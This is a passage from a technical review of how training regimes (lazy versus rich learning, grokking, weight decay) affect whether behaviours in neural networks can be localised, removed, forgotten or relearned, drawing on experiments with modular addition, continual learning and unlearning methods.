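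Repeating the first kind of cut throughout training shows how storage changed. For the first 1,400 passes, the training loss fell even with the five frequencies removed, because the memorised answers were spread over many frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the cut did increasing damage as the network gradually replaced its memorised answers with the Fourier circuit, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The test loss dropped only later, when weight decay removed most of the memorised solution. Two saved copies from the middle period could therefore have almost the same losses but respond very differently to the cut.

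### Whether rich training produces the circuit

On the lazy-to-rich account of grokking, the network memorises during lazy training and forms the Fourier circuit during rich training. Kumar and colleagues tested this by repeating Nanda and colleagues' experiment with different output scales. Larger scales, which make training lazier, lengthened the delay before the network generalised. The delay shortened at smaller scales and had almost disappeared at a scale of 0.15.

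Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that a sharp transition occurs in a broad class of networks. The networks start with weights multiplied by a large factor α and train with a small weight decay λ. At first, weight decay shrinks the weights roughly in proportion to αe^(−λt), while their direction hardly changes. As long as the weights remain large, training is effectively lazy. This phase ends at about

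t = (1/λ) log α

when αe^(−λt) has fallen to about 1. Soon afterwards, the network moves towards a solution that separates the classes by as wide a margin as possible for the size of its weights. Increasing α from 10 to 100 doubles the wait, and so does halving the weight decay. The first phase is lazy in a slightly unusual sense, since the weights shrink a great deal even though the network still behaves like a linear model.

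Lyu and colleagues' experiment on modular addition is consistent with this account, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover the type of network they used. Trained on 40% of the sums modulo 97, the network fitted its training set within a million steps, but its accuracy on new sums was still close to chance. It needed about ten times as many steps to reach 100% on new sums. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed this jump in accuracy. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but gradually.

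These experiments link the regime to when a network generalises. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain why a lazy network struggles so much with the task. Since the inputs are arbitrary labels, shuffling them makes no difference to a network with random starting weights. On average, its neural tangent kernel therefore can't depend on the values of the numbers, only on whether two sums share their first number, their second number, both or neither.

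A training step on 3 + 5 therefore changes the output on 3 + 6 exactly as much as on 3 + 90. The training examples most similar to a new sum also all have different answers from it. If p = 113 and 3 + 5 is missing from the training set, no other sum that starts with 3 or ends with 5 has the answer 8. By the same reasoning, training a lazy network to forget its answer to 3 + 5 would change its output on every other sum that starts with 3 or ends with 5, unless the training also included those sums.

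Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method with this symmetry can't do much better than always outputting zero unless it trains on at least a fixed fraction of all the sums, however large p is. Rich networks that fit the data with a wide margin relative to their largest weight need a fraction that shrinks roughly as 1/p^(1/3), so a modulus eight times as large requires about half the fraction. In experiments, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted its training set, and then changed by orders of magnitude more. Starting with smaller weights shortened and eventually eliminated the delay between fitting and generalising, but it also slowed training.

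The lower bound applies to squared error. A network can have a large squared error and still rank the correct answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for accuracy.

This is good evidence for part of the first link, that the training regime shapes storage. When trained on a modest share of the sums, a lazy network memorises the answers, while a rich one can learn a compact circuit. But the lazy network doesn't learn the rule, so the two networks have learned different behaviours, and that alone could explain why they differ in what they store.

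The role of weight decay is also unsettled. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or other regularisation. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with p = 23 on 90% of the sums, and it grokked without any regularisation, while its weights grew. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation as unclear. Weight decay matters for removal because it might erase memorised sums even if it isn't what makes the network learn the rule.

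Periodic structure in a network's weights also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned to add. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then went back to memorising while its representation of the numbers was periodic.

### Localised in frequencies, spread over neurons

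In Nanda and colleagues' network, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity for 433 of the 512 neurons. Most neurons therefore specialised, but 44 of them shared frequency 14, so deleting a few would probably not remove that frequency.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why a network benefits from so many neurons per frequency. In their two-layer networks, which had 512 neurons and used p = 23, each neuron again settled on one frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared, with an average of about 47 neurons each. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but neurons that share a frequency have different phases, meaning their waves peak at different points on the circle. Adding their outputs therefore cancels the noise, in something like a majority vote.

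A solution that Pearce and colleagues constructed shows how the cancellation works. It uses one frequency and spaces the neurons evenly around a circle, with an angle θ between neighbours. Each neuron squares its input. With ω = 2π/p, neuron i contributes the following to the score of answer c, apart from a factor that is the same for every neuron and answer:

cos((a + b − c)ω) + 2 cos(cω − 2iθ) + cos((a + b + c)ω − 4iθ)

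The first term is the useful signal and is the same for every neuron. The other two depend on the neuron's position and cancel exactly if there are at least five neurons, so five are enough for perfect accuracy. Deleting one of the five leaves the unwanted terms uncancelled, and with p = 67 the answer can then be off by up to nine places. If 45 neurons share the frequency instead, deleting one shifts the peak by less than one place, and a network with several frequencies could usually correct the error.

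So the circuit uses few frequencies and directions, but its neurons are highly redundant. Removing a frequency by deleting neurons requires finding and deleting nearly the whole group, which also removes anything else those neurons do. The group's members differ between networks. He et al. show that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the outcome depends on the neuron's random starting weights. The frequency with the largest initial size and the best initial match between the neuron's input and output phases grows fastest. Rich training makes each neuron specialise, but anyone removing a frequency has to find its neurons again in each network.

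The number of frequencies also depends on the architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learn every available frequency. If the network has another hidden layer, or learns its own representation of the numbers, the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with the modulus. All of these networks learn new features, so the distinction between lazy and rich training can't alone explain why some use fewer frequencies.

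They also prove a formula for how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally, so that the correct answer scores m. With a probability of at least ρ, the correct answer leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score when p = 113, and nine are enough when p = 11,300. Trained transformers use about this many. More frequencies give a larger lead, so more of them must be removed before the network starts making mistakes.

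Networks can also use the same frequencies in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes a "clock" algorithm, which adds the two angles as described above, from a "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two points on the circle and works from their midpoint. Which algorithm a network learns changes sharply with its width and the strength of its attention mechanism. A network often contains several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and it can contain both clock and pizza circuits.

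McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza circuits are versions of one more general method, in which each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its own circle, and the network finds the answer that the sets have in common. That may be the better description of what the network computes, but someone trying to remove the behaviour still has to disable every circuit that can produce the answer. Cutting one clock circuit would do little if several pizza circuits remained.

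Even the claim that the circuit uses few frequencies depends on how one defines a frequency. In earlier work, networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use all of them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to an unsuitable choice of waves. When p is prime, the powers of a suitable number run through all the non-zero remainders. With p = 7, for example, the powers of 3 leave remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two numbers then amounts to adding exponents. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The paper measures waves along this reordered list and finds that a transformer trained on multiplication with p = 113 uses only a few, and that its neurons fall into clear groups. A researcher who tried only the original waves would have concluded that there was nothing compact to cut.

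### Cutting out memorised answers

The cuts described so far destroy the rule, but someone who wants to remove private records or false information from a model needs to remove particular memorised items and keep the general ability. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, tested whether this is possible by giving some of the training sums random wrong answers, which a network can fit only by memorising them.

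In one of their main settings, two-layer networks trained on half of all the sums, and 35% of the training answers were wrong. Without regularisation, a network could learn the wrong answers and still get nearly every new sum right. To see how it managed both, Doshi and colleagues gave each neuron a score for how strongly its weights concentrate on particular frequencies. If v₁, v₂ and so on are the sizes of the frequency components, the score is

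Σvᵢ⁴ / (Σvᵢ²)²

The score equals 1 if everything is in one component and 1/p if all the components are equal. The neurons fell into two distinct groups, one with high scores and one with low.

Doshi and colleagues then deleted neurons in order of score. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons first removed the memorised wrong answers, while accuracy on new sums and correctly labelled training sums stayed high. When they started with the highest-scoring neurons, the network lost the ability to do new sums but kept the wrong answers. The two deletion orders damaged different abilities, so the result can't be explained by one group of neurons being more important to the network overall.

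This is the clearest support in modular arithmetic for the second link, that localised storage allows clean removal. The memorised answers were localised to a group of neurons, although they may well have been spread out within it. Deleting the group removes all the wrong answers at once, but this doesn't show that one could remove a single wrong answer and leave the others. Separating the two groups also depends on knowing in advance that the rule uses waves, because the score is based on that fact. For most behaviours of a language model, nobody knows what the equivalent score would be.

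Regularisation can remove the wrong answers during training, without any pruning. With enough weight decay, the networks first grokked and then stopped reproducing the wrong answers, so training accuracy fell from 100% to roughly the share of correct labels. They gave the true answer for many of the mislabelled sums. The wrong answers stayed in the training set, so the forgetting withstood continued training on them. But weight decay was still acting, and an attacker who wanted to restore the wrong answers could switch it off.

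Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, show how sensitive this is to the strength of weight decay. They trained networks on 80% of the sums, with wrong answers for 10% of the training examples:

| Weight decay | Correctly labelled training sums | Wrongly labelled training sums | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorised | Failed |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorised | Learned |
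| 0.0005 | Learned | Forgotten | Learned |
| 0.001 | Failed to converge | Failed to converge | Failed to converge |

Most neurons shrank towards zero. The few that grew were concentrated on one frequency, and almost all of their growth came from the correctly labelled examples. Wrong labels don't follow a common pattern, so they don't push such neurons in a consistent direction.

Doshi and colleagues also found that two forms of regularisation can both let a network ignore the wrong answers and do the sums correctly, but affect its memorising neurons differently. Weight decay turned them into neurons that contribute to the rule. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activity during training, left them in place but reduced their contribution to the output. The second case looks like suppression, because restoring that contribution might be enough to bring the wrong answers back.

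### Removing frequencies one at a time

The Fourier circuit also appears in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one after another and update an internal state. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on 30% of the sums with p = 113. It used six frequencies, and two directions in the final layer corresponded to each of them. Rangamani removed the frequencies from this layer, first individually and then cumulatively:

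| Frequency | Accuracy with only this one removed | Accuracy with this and all those above removed |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 100% | 100% |
| 29 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 54 | 100% | 87.3% |
| 6 | 99.4% | 28.3% |
| 15 | 100% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.885% |

The last figure is chance level. No single frequency is necessary, since the network can still identify the correct answer from the others. A researcher who tested the frequencies one at a time and looked only at accuracy might conclude that none of them mattered.

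In an ideal circuit, any one frequency would be enough, but with only frequency 20 left, the network got 6.2% of answers right. This is probably because a single frequency separates the correct answer from the others by very little. With p = 113, the correct answer scores higher than the closest wrong answers by only 0.15% of the maximum score, while the network's representation of frequency 20 was off by about 1.4%. Several frequencies together make the gap large enough to tolerate such errors.

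Rangamani could remove a single frequency cleanly only from the final layer. In earlier layers, the main directions mixed several frequencies, so removing everything related to one of them weakened others and reduced accuracy. The cleanest removal is therefore possible where the most computation has already happened. Removing all six frequencies from the final layer reduces accuracy to chance, but the internal state still contains the cosines and sines of the summed angles, so the network has lost only the last step of the computation. This is the problem for the third link that the two-layer calculation predicted, now in a nonlinear network.

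### Ungrokking

A network can also lose the rule without anyone cutting it out. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) start from the idea that weight decay favours whichever circuit produces confident answers from the smallest weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights with each additional training example, while the weights needed to implement the rule stay the same size. Weight decay therefore favours the rule when the dataset is above a critical size and memorising when it is below.

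"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" predicted that a network that had grokked would lose the rule if it continued to train on a dataset well below the critical size, and its experiments showed this effect, which the paper calls ungrokking. The smaller dataset can be a subset of the original one, so the network never sees an example that contradicts the rule. It goes back to memorising because memorising so few examples takes smaller weights than the rule does, and weight decay favours smaller weights. The theory also predicts that the strength of weight decay affects how long this takes but not how much the network ends up forgetting.

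Ungrokking resembles unlearning by continued training on the retain set. If someone deletes most of the training sums and keeps too few to support the rule, the baseline, a network retrained from scratch on the remaining sums, would memorise those sums and fail on the others. Ungrokking brings the original network to much the same performance. But if the remaining dataset is well above the critical size, the retrained network also learns the rule and correctly answers the deleted sums.

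It is less clear whether ungrokking leaves a remnant of the rule. Varma and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which two circuits compete. The less efficient circuit either vanishes or survives at low strength, depending on how steeply outputs grow with the size of the weights. If it survives, a network could fail nearly every new sum and still relearn the rule faster than one that never learned it, as with the partly removed direction in the two-layer calculation.

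Even a rich feature, such as a compact circuit that took thousands of passes to form, can disappear during ordinary training on correct data. Whether it survives depends on how it formed and on the data and regularisation used in later training.

### Whether the cut behaviour returns

Nanda, Doshi, Rangamani and their colleagues all tested their networks immediately after making the cuts. They didn't retrain the networks to see how fast they recovered, so their experiments don't test the fourth link. Ungrokking does involve further training, but that training is what removes the behaviour.

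The circuits suggest that retraining only the final layer after Rangamani's cut should restore addition quickly, because the layers below still supply everything it needs. Deleting the memorising neurons in Doshi and colleagues' networks removes their input weights as well as their output weights, so relearning the wrong answers should be slower than after only turning those neurons down. The network might still memorise those answers again fairly quickly using the remaining neurons.

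Such an experiment could also compare training regimes by removing a memorised set of wrong answers, which both kinds of network can learn. Modular addition would be a poor choice of behaviour to remove, because a lazy network trained on a modest share of the sums never learns the rule. An experimenter could teach both networks the same wrong answers, remove them in the same way and count how many steps each network needs to relearn them, compared with its own retrained baseline.

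## Experiments that vary the training regime directly

A network that has memorised sums and one that has learned to add differ in both behaviour and training, so either could explain a difference in how removable the behaviour is. Some experiments avoid this problem by teaching every network the same tasks and changing only the scale of the starting weights or the output. They examine how the network stores the tasks, or how well it retains one task after learning another.

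### Two tasks in one network

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained small networks with 100 hidden neurons on two tasks that use the same images. Each image shows a blurred blob in one of 25 positions on a grid. In one task the correct output depends on the blob's horizontal position, and in the other on its vertical position. Two extra inputs indicate which task applies, and the tasks alternated randomly during training. The researchers varied the scale of the starting weights from 0.01 (rich) to 3 (lazy) and trained 30 networks at each scale.

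The lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but their hidden activity mostly kept the layout of the inputs, with both positions represented in both tasks. The rich networks compressed whichever position didn't matter for the current task. A rich network needed only three directions of hidden activity to keep its full accuracy, while a lazy one needed eight.

The rich networks were also more localised by neuron. Up to about 60% of their hidden neurons responded in only one of the two tasks. A neuron in these networks outputs zero when its total input is negative, and training switched neurons off in one task by making their total input negative. For example, if a neuron receives +2 in the first task and −2 in the second, and the image adds between −1 and 1, its total input in the first task is between 1 and 3, so its output varies with the image. In the second task the total is between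 −3 and −1, so it outputs zero.

Flesch and colleagues then silenced different groups of neurons. In rich networks, silencing the neurons that responded in both tasks did not reduce accuracy, while silencing the task-specific ones reduced it to about 70%. The remaining neurons applied a single compromise rule to both tasks, which worked only when the tasks required the same answer. Silencing the neurons for just one task impaired performance only on that task. In lazy networks, it made no substantial difference which group they silenced.

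This is good causal evidence for the first two links, because only the starting scale differed between the networks. The difference in storage also remained when Flesch and colleagues changed the learning rate. Weight decay gave networks with a lazy start the same kind of storage as rich ones, so the starting scale matters only through the training that follows.

But the localisation is fairly coarse. If the two tasks share the task-specific neurons equally, removing one task means silencing about 30 of the 100 neurons. The tasks also came with an explicit signal that training could use to separate them. No such signal would set apart three particular images within one task, and the experiment gives no reason to expect separate neurons that could be silenced to remove only the answers for those images.

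The best place to cut may also depend on the architecture. Flesch and colleagues trained a deeper image network on a similar pair of tasks. In the rich version, the middle layers separated the two tasks, while the deepest layers arranged inputs from both tasks by the required answer. A cut in the middle layers should therefore be more selective than one near the output. In the recurrent network that learned modular addition, however, the cleanest cut was in the final layer.

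### Rich networks without specialised neurons

Rich training doesn't always produce task-specific neurons. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, show that this also depends on differences between the neurons' starting weights. They analyse a linear network with two hidden neurons that race to learn the same pattern. The speed of each neuron increases with

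k = √(4s² + λ²)

where s is the strength of the pattern in the data, and λ is the square of the neuron's output weight minus the sum of the squares of its input weights. Training leaves λ unchanged. If s = 1, a neuron with λ = 0 has k = 2 and a neuron with λ = 4 has k ≈ 4.5. The faster neuron may learn the whole pattern before the slower one gets going, which leaves no error for the slower one to learn from. If both neurons start with the same weights, they learn together and share the pattern. Both outcomes occur within the rich regime.

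Jarvis and colleagues found that specialisation in their nonlinear networks depended most on how unequal the starting output weights were. They also varied the starting weights of a model that compresses and reconstructs images. Smaller weights in the early layers, balanced by larger ones in the last layer, made individual hidden units correspond more cleanly to separate properties of the images but hardly changed the reconstruction error.

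For networks outside the lazy regime, *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (2024) similarly distinguishes sparse coding, in which only a small group of neurons carries the learned information, from redundant coding, in which a large group of neurons shares all of it.

Starting weights also influence which layers become specific to a task. In the linear networks of *From Lazy to Rich*, layers that start with small weights become task-specific, while layers that start with large weights remain general-purpose. Knowing only that a network was trained in the rich regime is therefore not enough to identify which layer or neurons to edit.

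Specialisation affects how well methods that target individual weights work. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, protects an old task by penalising changes to the weights it estimates are important to that task. Jarvis and colleagues found that this works well if the network has specialised, because neurons the old task doesn't use are free to learn the new one. Otherwise all the neurons are about equally important, so the penalty either prevents new learning or fails to protect the old task. An unlearning method that looks for the weights most important to a forget set would probably have the same difficulty in a network that hasn't specialised.

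Rich networks also differ in what they discard. *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) calls a representation exclusive if it keeps only the information the task requires. Exclusive representations help with removal because retraining a later layer can't reconnect a feature the network has discarded.

However, exclusive representations are sensitive to the details of training. Farrell and colleagues describe a recurrent network that discarded irrelevant information under one optimiser but adopted a lazy solution under plain stochastic gradient descent. Weight decay and noise both encourage compression. In their image classifier experiments, randomly silencing neurons during training made the hidden activity for images of the same class cluster more tightly. Compression often increases gradually across layers, so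 an early layer may retain information that a later one has lost.

### Forgetting as training becomes richer

Networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Graldi and colleagues tested how this depends on richness. They trained residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers, to classify images in Split-CIFAR10, a dataset that divides ten classes into tasks learned one after another. To vary richness, they changed γ₀, dividing the network's output by γ₀√N, where N is the width, and multiplying the learning rate by γ₀²N.

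They measured forgetting as the average proportion of accuracy lost. A fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50% forgetting, as does a fall from 60% to 30%. Measuring the loss in percentage points would make forgetting look worse in networks that had learned the tasks better.

Forgetting was low and nearly constant for γ₀ below about 0.1, and rose sharply above that. The change in hidden features during later tasks followed nearly the same curve. Final accuracy across all the tasks was highest at a γ₀ of about 0.1, whatever the network's width. Lazier networks, with a lower γ₀, learned less. Raising γ₀ above 0.1 made the networks richer, but they learned each task only slightly better and forgot much more. But when the networks trained on all ten classes together, richer training was better.

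*Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble* also associates catastrophic forgetting with the move from lazy to rich training. The neural tangent kernel gives some idea of why. For two tasks and a squared-error loss, Graldi and colleagues show that the loss on the first task changes during training on the second at a rate of

−Σ Δ(x) K(x, x′) Δ(x′)

Here x is an example from the first task, x′ is an example from the second, and Δ is the target minus the network's output. If K is zero for every such pair, learning the second task doesn't harm performance on the first. But K changes in the rich regime, so examples that barely affected each other at first can begin to interfere. The equation holds at every level of richness, so it doesn't by itself explain why forgetting rises so sharply.

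Width reduced forgetting only when it made the network lazier or the network was already fairly lazy:

| Scaling | Effect of greater width on forgetting |
|---|---|
| Default, which becomes lazier with width | Reduces it |
| Feature learning held constant, γ₀ below about 0.1 | Reduces it |
| Feature learning held constant, γ₀ above about 0.1 | Little or no benefit |

This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed. Some found that wider networks forget less, but another found that this advantage disappears with longer training. Graldi and colleagues repeated that experiment and found that longer training at reasonably large learning rates changes the kernel more, which takes the network out of the lazy regime. In their preliminary tests that held feature learning constant, adding layers neither increased nor reduced forgetting.

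The threshold of 0.1 may partly reflect the choice of learning rate. The learning rate grows with the square of γ₀, so raising γ₀ from 0.1 to 1 makes it 100 times larger. Graldi and colleagues suggest that this larger rate may be too high for rich networks and could contribute to the sharp rise. The threshold also depends on the data, so it isn't a general boundary between durable and fragile behaviours.

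A bigger problem for the conjecture is that γ₀ was the same for every task in a sequence, so a network that learned the first task richly also learned the later ones under a setting that favoured rich training. The main comparison therefore can't show whether the first task was lost because of how the network had stored it or because the later training was so disruptive. If storage is responsible, removability depends on how the original model was trained, but if the later training is responsible, the regime of the fine-tuning matters more.

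### Similar tasks and reused features

Another experiment by Graldi and colleagues partly separates the two explanations. They divided TinyImageNet, a larger collection of images, into tasks and varied the number of classes per task. With many classes per task, forgetting first rose and then fell as γ₀ increased. The first task had taught the network features that were useful for the later ones, so later training hardly changed them. The network therefore became effectively lazy after the first task. This shows that rich learning followed by lazy learning can cause little forgetting, which suggests that the regime of the later training matters a great deal.

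They also varied similarity more directly by shuffling smaller or larger parts of images of handwritten digits. When the tasks were more similar, features changed less and the sharp rise in forgetting occurred at a larger γ₀. The best level of richness also moved closer to 1. A summary in the paper's introduction reverses this relationship, but the experiments clearly show that more similar tasks allow richer training.

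Similarity between tasks can also make forgetting worse. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught two-layer linear networks the locations on a circle where imaginary plants grow in summer and in winter. In the first task, every plant's winter location was a fixed angle from its summer location, such as 120° clockwise. The second task used new plants and a different angle. They then returned the networks to the first set of plants.

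When the second angle differed from the first by 30°, rich and lazy networks behaved very differently:

| Measure | Rich | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of applying the second rule to the first plants | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Angle between the hidden directions used for the two tasks | 0.49° | 75.1° |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location was never in the training data | 0.94 | 0.59 |

The rich networks had learned a general rule and reused the same hidden directions for the second task, so learning it overwrote the first rule. The lazy networks kept the tasks separate but generalised poorly. When the angles differed by 180°, however, networks with small starting weights formed a separate set of directions for the second task and didn't forget the first. Whether two behaviours use the same hidden directions therefore depends on how they are related as well as on the training regime.

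The results for similar tasks conflict less than they seem to. Graldi and colleagues made the tasks' images more alike, which let the network use the same features without changing them much. In Holton and colleagues' experiment, similar rules led the network to use the same features but required it to change them. Jarvis and colleagues find that networks with specialised neurons can forget most when tasks are moderately similar, while unspecialised networks forget steadily less as similarity increases.

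This raises the possibility that a network could forget its unlearning training. If someone suppresses a behaviour by fine-tuning, the network has learned that suppression, and rich training on a related task could overwrite it. The loss of safety behaviour through later fine-tuning may be an example.

### Why forgetting is different from removal

People who deliberately remove a behaviour choose a target and try to keep everything else. Catastrophic forgetting is an untargeted side effect of training on a new task. The training makes whatever changes help with that task, and one of those changes may break the old behaviour despite having little to do with the knowledge behind it.

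Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish two ways this can happen. The network may encode a feature less clearly, or later layers may stop reading it correctly. If φᵢ is the direction and strength with which a layer encodes feature i, they measure how clearly it does so by

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Suppose a layer encodes two features with equal strength. If their directions are perpendicular, C is 1 for both. It falls to 0.8 if they are 60° apart and to 0.5 if they coincide, when later layers can no longer tell them apart.

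Suppose training rotates both features by 90° and leaves the angle between them unchanged. C remains 1, but a later layer that still reads along the old direction receives none of the original signal. Accuracy on the old task could fall to chance even though the earlier layer encodes the feature as clearly as before. Retraining the later layer would restore accuracy. An unlearning method that lowered accuracy in this way would only have suppressed the behaviour.

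In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, a feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient and stays intact, unless weight decay makes it fade. The worst damage occurs when both tasks use a feature but need it to contribute in opposite ways. Masip and colleagues expect depth to increase the risk, because a change in any earlier layer can alter the features that later layers compute.

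Forgetting can also destroy features. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves that this happens in a simplified network when the neurons for an old task already overlap enough with the feature needed for a new task. These neurons lose their alignment with the old feature and turn towards the new one at least as fast as the neurons originally assigned to the new feature.

Graldi and colleagues' measurements don't show which of these happened in their rich networks. They measured changes in how similar the hidden activities for different images were to each other. Rotating all the features together leaves these similarities unchanged, so the large changes they found must involve more than rotation. But adding new features also changes the similarities, even if the old features survive. High forgetting in rich networks is therefore not evidence that rich training makes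 behaviours easier to remove completely.

### How quickly a forgotten task returns

Relearning speed would be a more direct test. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) measured it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Zhou taught the model invented facts, then trained it on unrelated new ones until it had partly forgotten the originals. The model then relearned the originals with about 18% fewer updates than it needed to learn facts it had never seen. It also relearned them faster than it learned facts for which it had seen the names and possible answers but not the connection between them, so the advantage did not come only from familiar words.

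The model still slightly favoured the correct answers before relearning, but the relearning advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. It is much smaller than the early fifteenfold advantage in the two-layer calculation, where an edit left half of the learned structure intact. Zhou used one model and one training procedure, so the experiment doesn't show whether lazier or richer learning would have left a stronger trace.

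Of these experiments, Holton and colleagues' comes closest to a relearning test. When their networks returned to the first set of plants, training resumed on the summer locations but not the winter ones. The rich networks kept applying the second rule, so training on closely related data didn't bring back the first. But this was a weak attack, because the summer locations contain no information about the angle.

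If training had included the winter locations, the rich networks might have recovered quickly, because they already had the directions they needed and the rule had shifted by only 30°. But a rich network trained only on the second task would also have had those directions, and might have learned the first rule just as fast. A fair test would therefore need such a network for comparison.

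## Whether memorised or generalised solutions are easier to unlearn

The experiments so far mostly measured forgetting as a side effect of later learning. Two recent papers use methods designed for unlearning, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, Liang and Li conclude that a network unlearns more easily after it has grokked, and so has learned to generalise. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) conclude that a network unlearns more easily if it has memorised its training data. Both papers attribute the difficulty of unlearning to overlap between the forget set and the retain set, but they disagree about which kind of training reduces that overlap.

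### How overlap causes collateral damage

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, moves the weights in whichever direction raises the loss on the forget set. If g_f and g_r are the gradients of the average loss on the forget set and the retain set, a small step of size η changes the retain loss by about

η g_f · g_r

When the two gradients point in similar directions, this number is positive, and the network gets worse on data its owner wants to keep.

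Graldi and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to describe the same kind of interference between two tasks. Here, the forget and retain sets take the place of the tasks. Lazy training can change the overlap only through the slopes of the loss, while rich training also changes the kernel, which could increase or reduce the overlap.

A method can avoid the damage by leaving out the part of each step that lies along g_r. The rest of the step still raises the forget loss, but at only 1 − c² of the original rate, where c is the cosine similarity between the gradients. For an image classifier, Liang and Li report c = 0.999 before grokking and 0.426 after, which would leave about 0.2% and 82% of the original rate respectively. If they are right, grokking makes a very large difference. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) also requires each step to achieve a certain amount of forgetting, and derives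 a level of difficulty beyond which no small step can do so without raising the retain loss.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, calculate how using gradient ascent to remove one example from a linear regression model affects its error on the examples it keeps. For a large training set, the extra squared error on a kept example, compared with retraining, is proportional to (x_q · x_f)², where x_q and x_f are the features of the kept and removed examples. Doubling the overlap x_q · x_f therefore quadruples the extra squared error. They saw a similar pattern after removing the digit 9 from a network trained on handwritten digits. The other digits lost more accuracy the closer their hidden features were to those of 9.

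Overlap does harm only if the method pushes the forget examples towards the wrong answers. A network retrained without a particular photograph of a cat would often still recognise the cat. Training the original network to call that photograph a lorry will also make it more likely to call similar photographs lorries. Dolgova and Stich therefore train a small network on the retained images closest to the forget set, and use its predictions as the new targets. On CIFAR-100, this brought the unlearned network substantially closer to a retrained one than random labels did.

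### Unlearning before and after grokking

Liang and Li trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and saved two copies. The first was the best early-stopped network from before grokking. The second came from after a late rise in test accuracy, typically around step 500,000. Their forget set consisted of 15% or 50% of the images in two of the ten classes. They applied five unlearning methods with the same settings to both copies and repeated each experiment three times. SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, gave these results with 15% of the images:

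| Copy | Forget images | Retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 86.3% → 85.4% | 79.3% → 78.5% | 73.7% → 73.1% |
| After grokking | 100% → 79.5% | 100% → 89.7% | 80.7% → 81.9% |

The grokked copy ended with lower accuracy than the other copy on the forget set and higher accuracy on everything else. At 15%, the other four methods gave the same ordering. At 50%, gradient ascent and a related method that also trains normally on the retain set left the two copies with almost the same accuracy on the forget set.

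The copies' different starting points make this comparison hard to interpret. SCRUB hardly changed the earlier copy, whose forget accuracy fell by 0.9 points, well within the variation between runs. It reduced the grokked copy's forget accuracy by 20.5 points and its retain accuracy by 10.3 points. The grokked copy therefore lost more retain accuracy in absolute terms. It looks better because it started with higher accuracy and lost less retain accuracy for each point of forgetting.

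The earlier copy is also a poor example of a memorising network. A network that is about to grok has normally fitted its training set already, but this copy still got about a fifth of its training images wrong. The grokked copy had memorised more by a common measure, which is how far accuracy on retained training images exceeds test accuracy. The gap was 19.3 points for the grokked copy and 5.5 points for the earlier one.

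A network retrained without the forget images would still have seen the other 85% of the images in the two classes, so it should do about as well on the forget images as on new images from those classes. If the two classes are about as hard as the rest, the target for the grokked copy is roughly 81%, and SCRUB's 79.5% is close. The combined ascent and descent method reduced forget accuracy to 47%, which is probably much too low, although Liang and Li count it as better forgetting.

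The paper repeats the experiment with a small convolutional network, where the results were much worse. SCRUB left the grokked version with 3.7% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 25.1% for the earlier version, but test accuracy fell from 65% to 28% and from 52% to 23%, respectively. Gradient ascent reduced test accuracy to 17% and 12%, where guessing would give 10%. The finding that grokked networks forget in 5 to 8 steps instead of 15 to 20 also comes from this network, and the method that produced it left test accuracy below 30% in both versions. Part of the apparent gain in efficiency may therefore be a faster loss of overall accuracy.

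### Comparison with a retrained network

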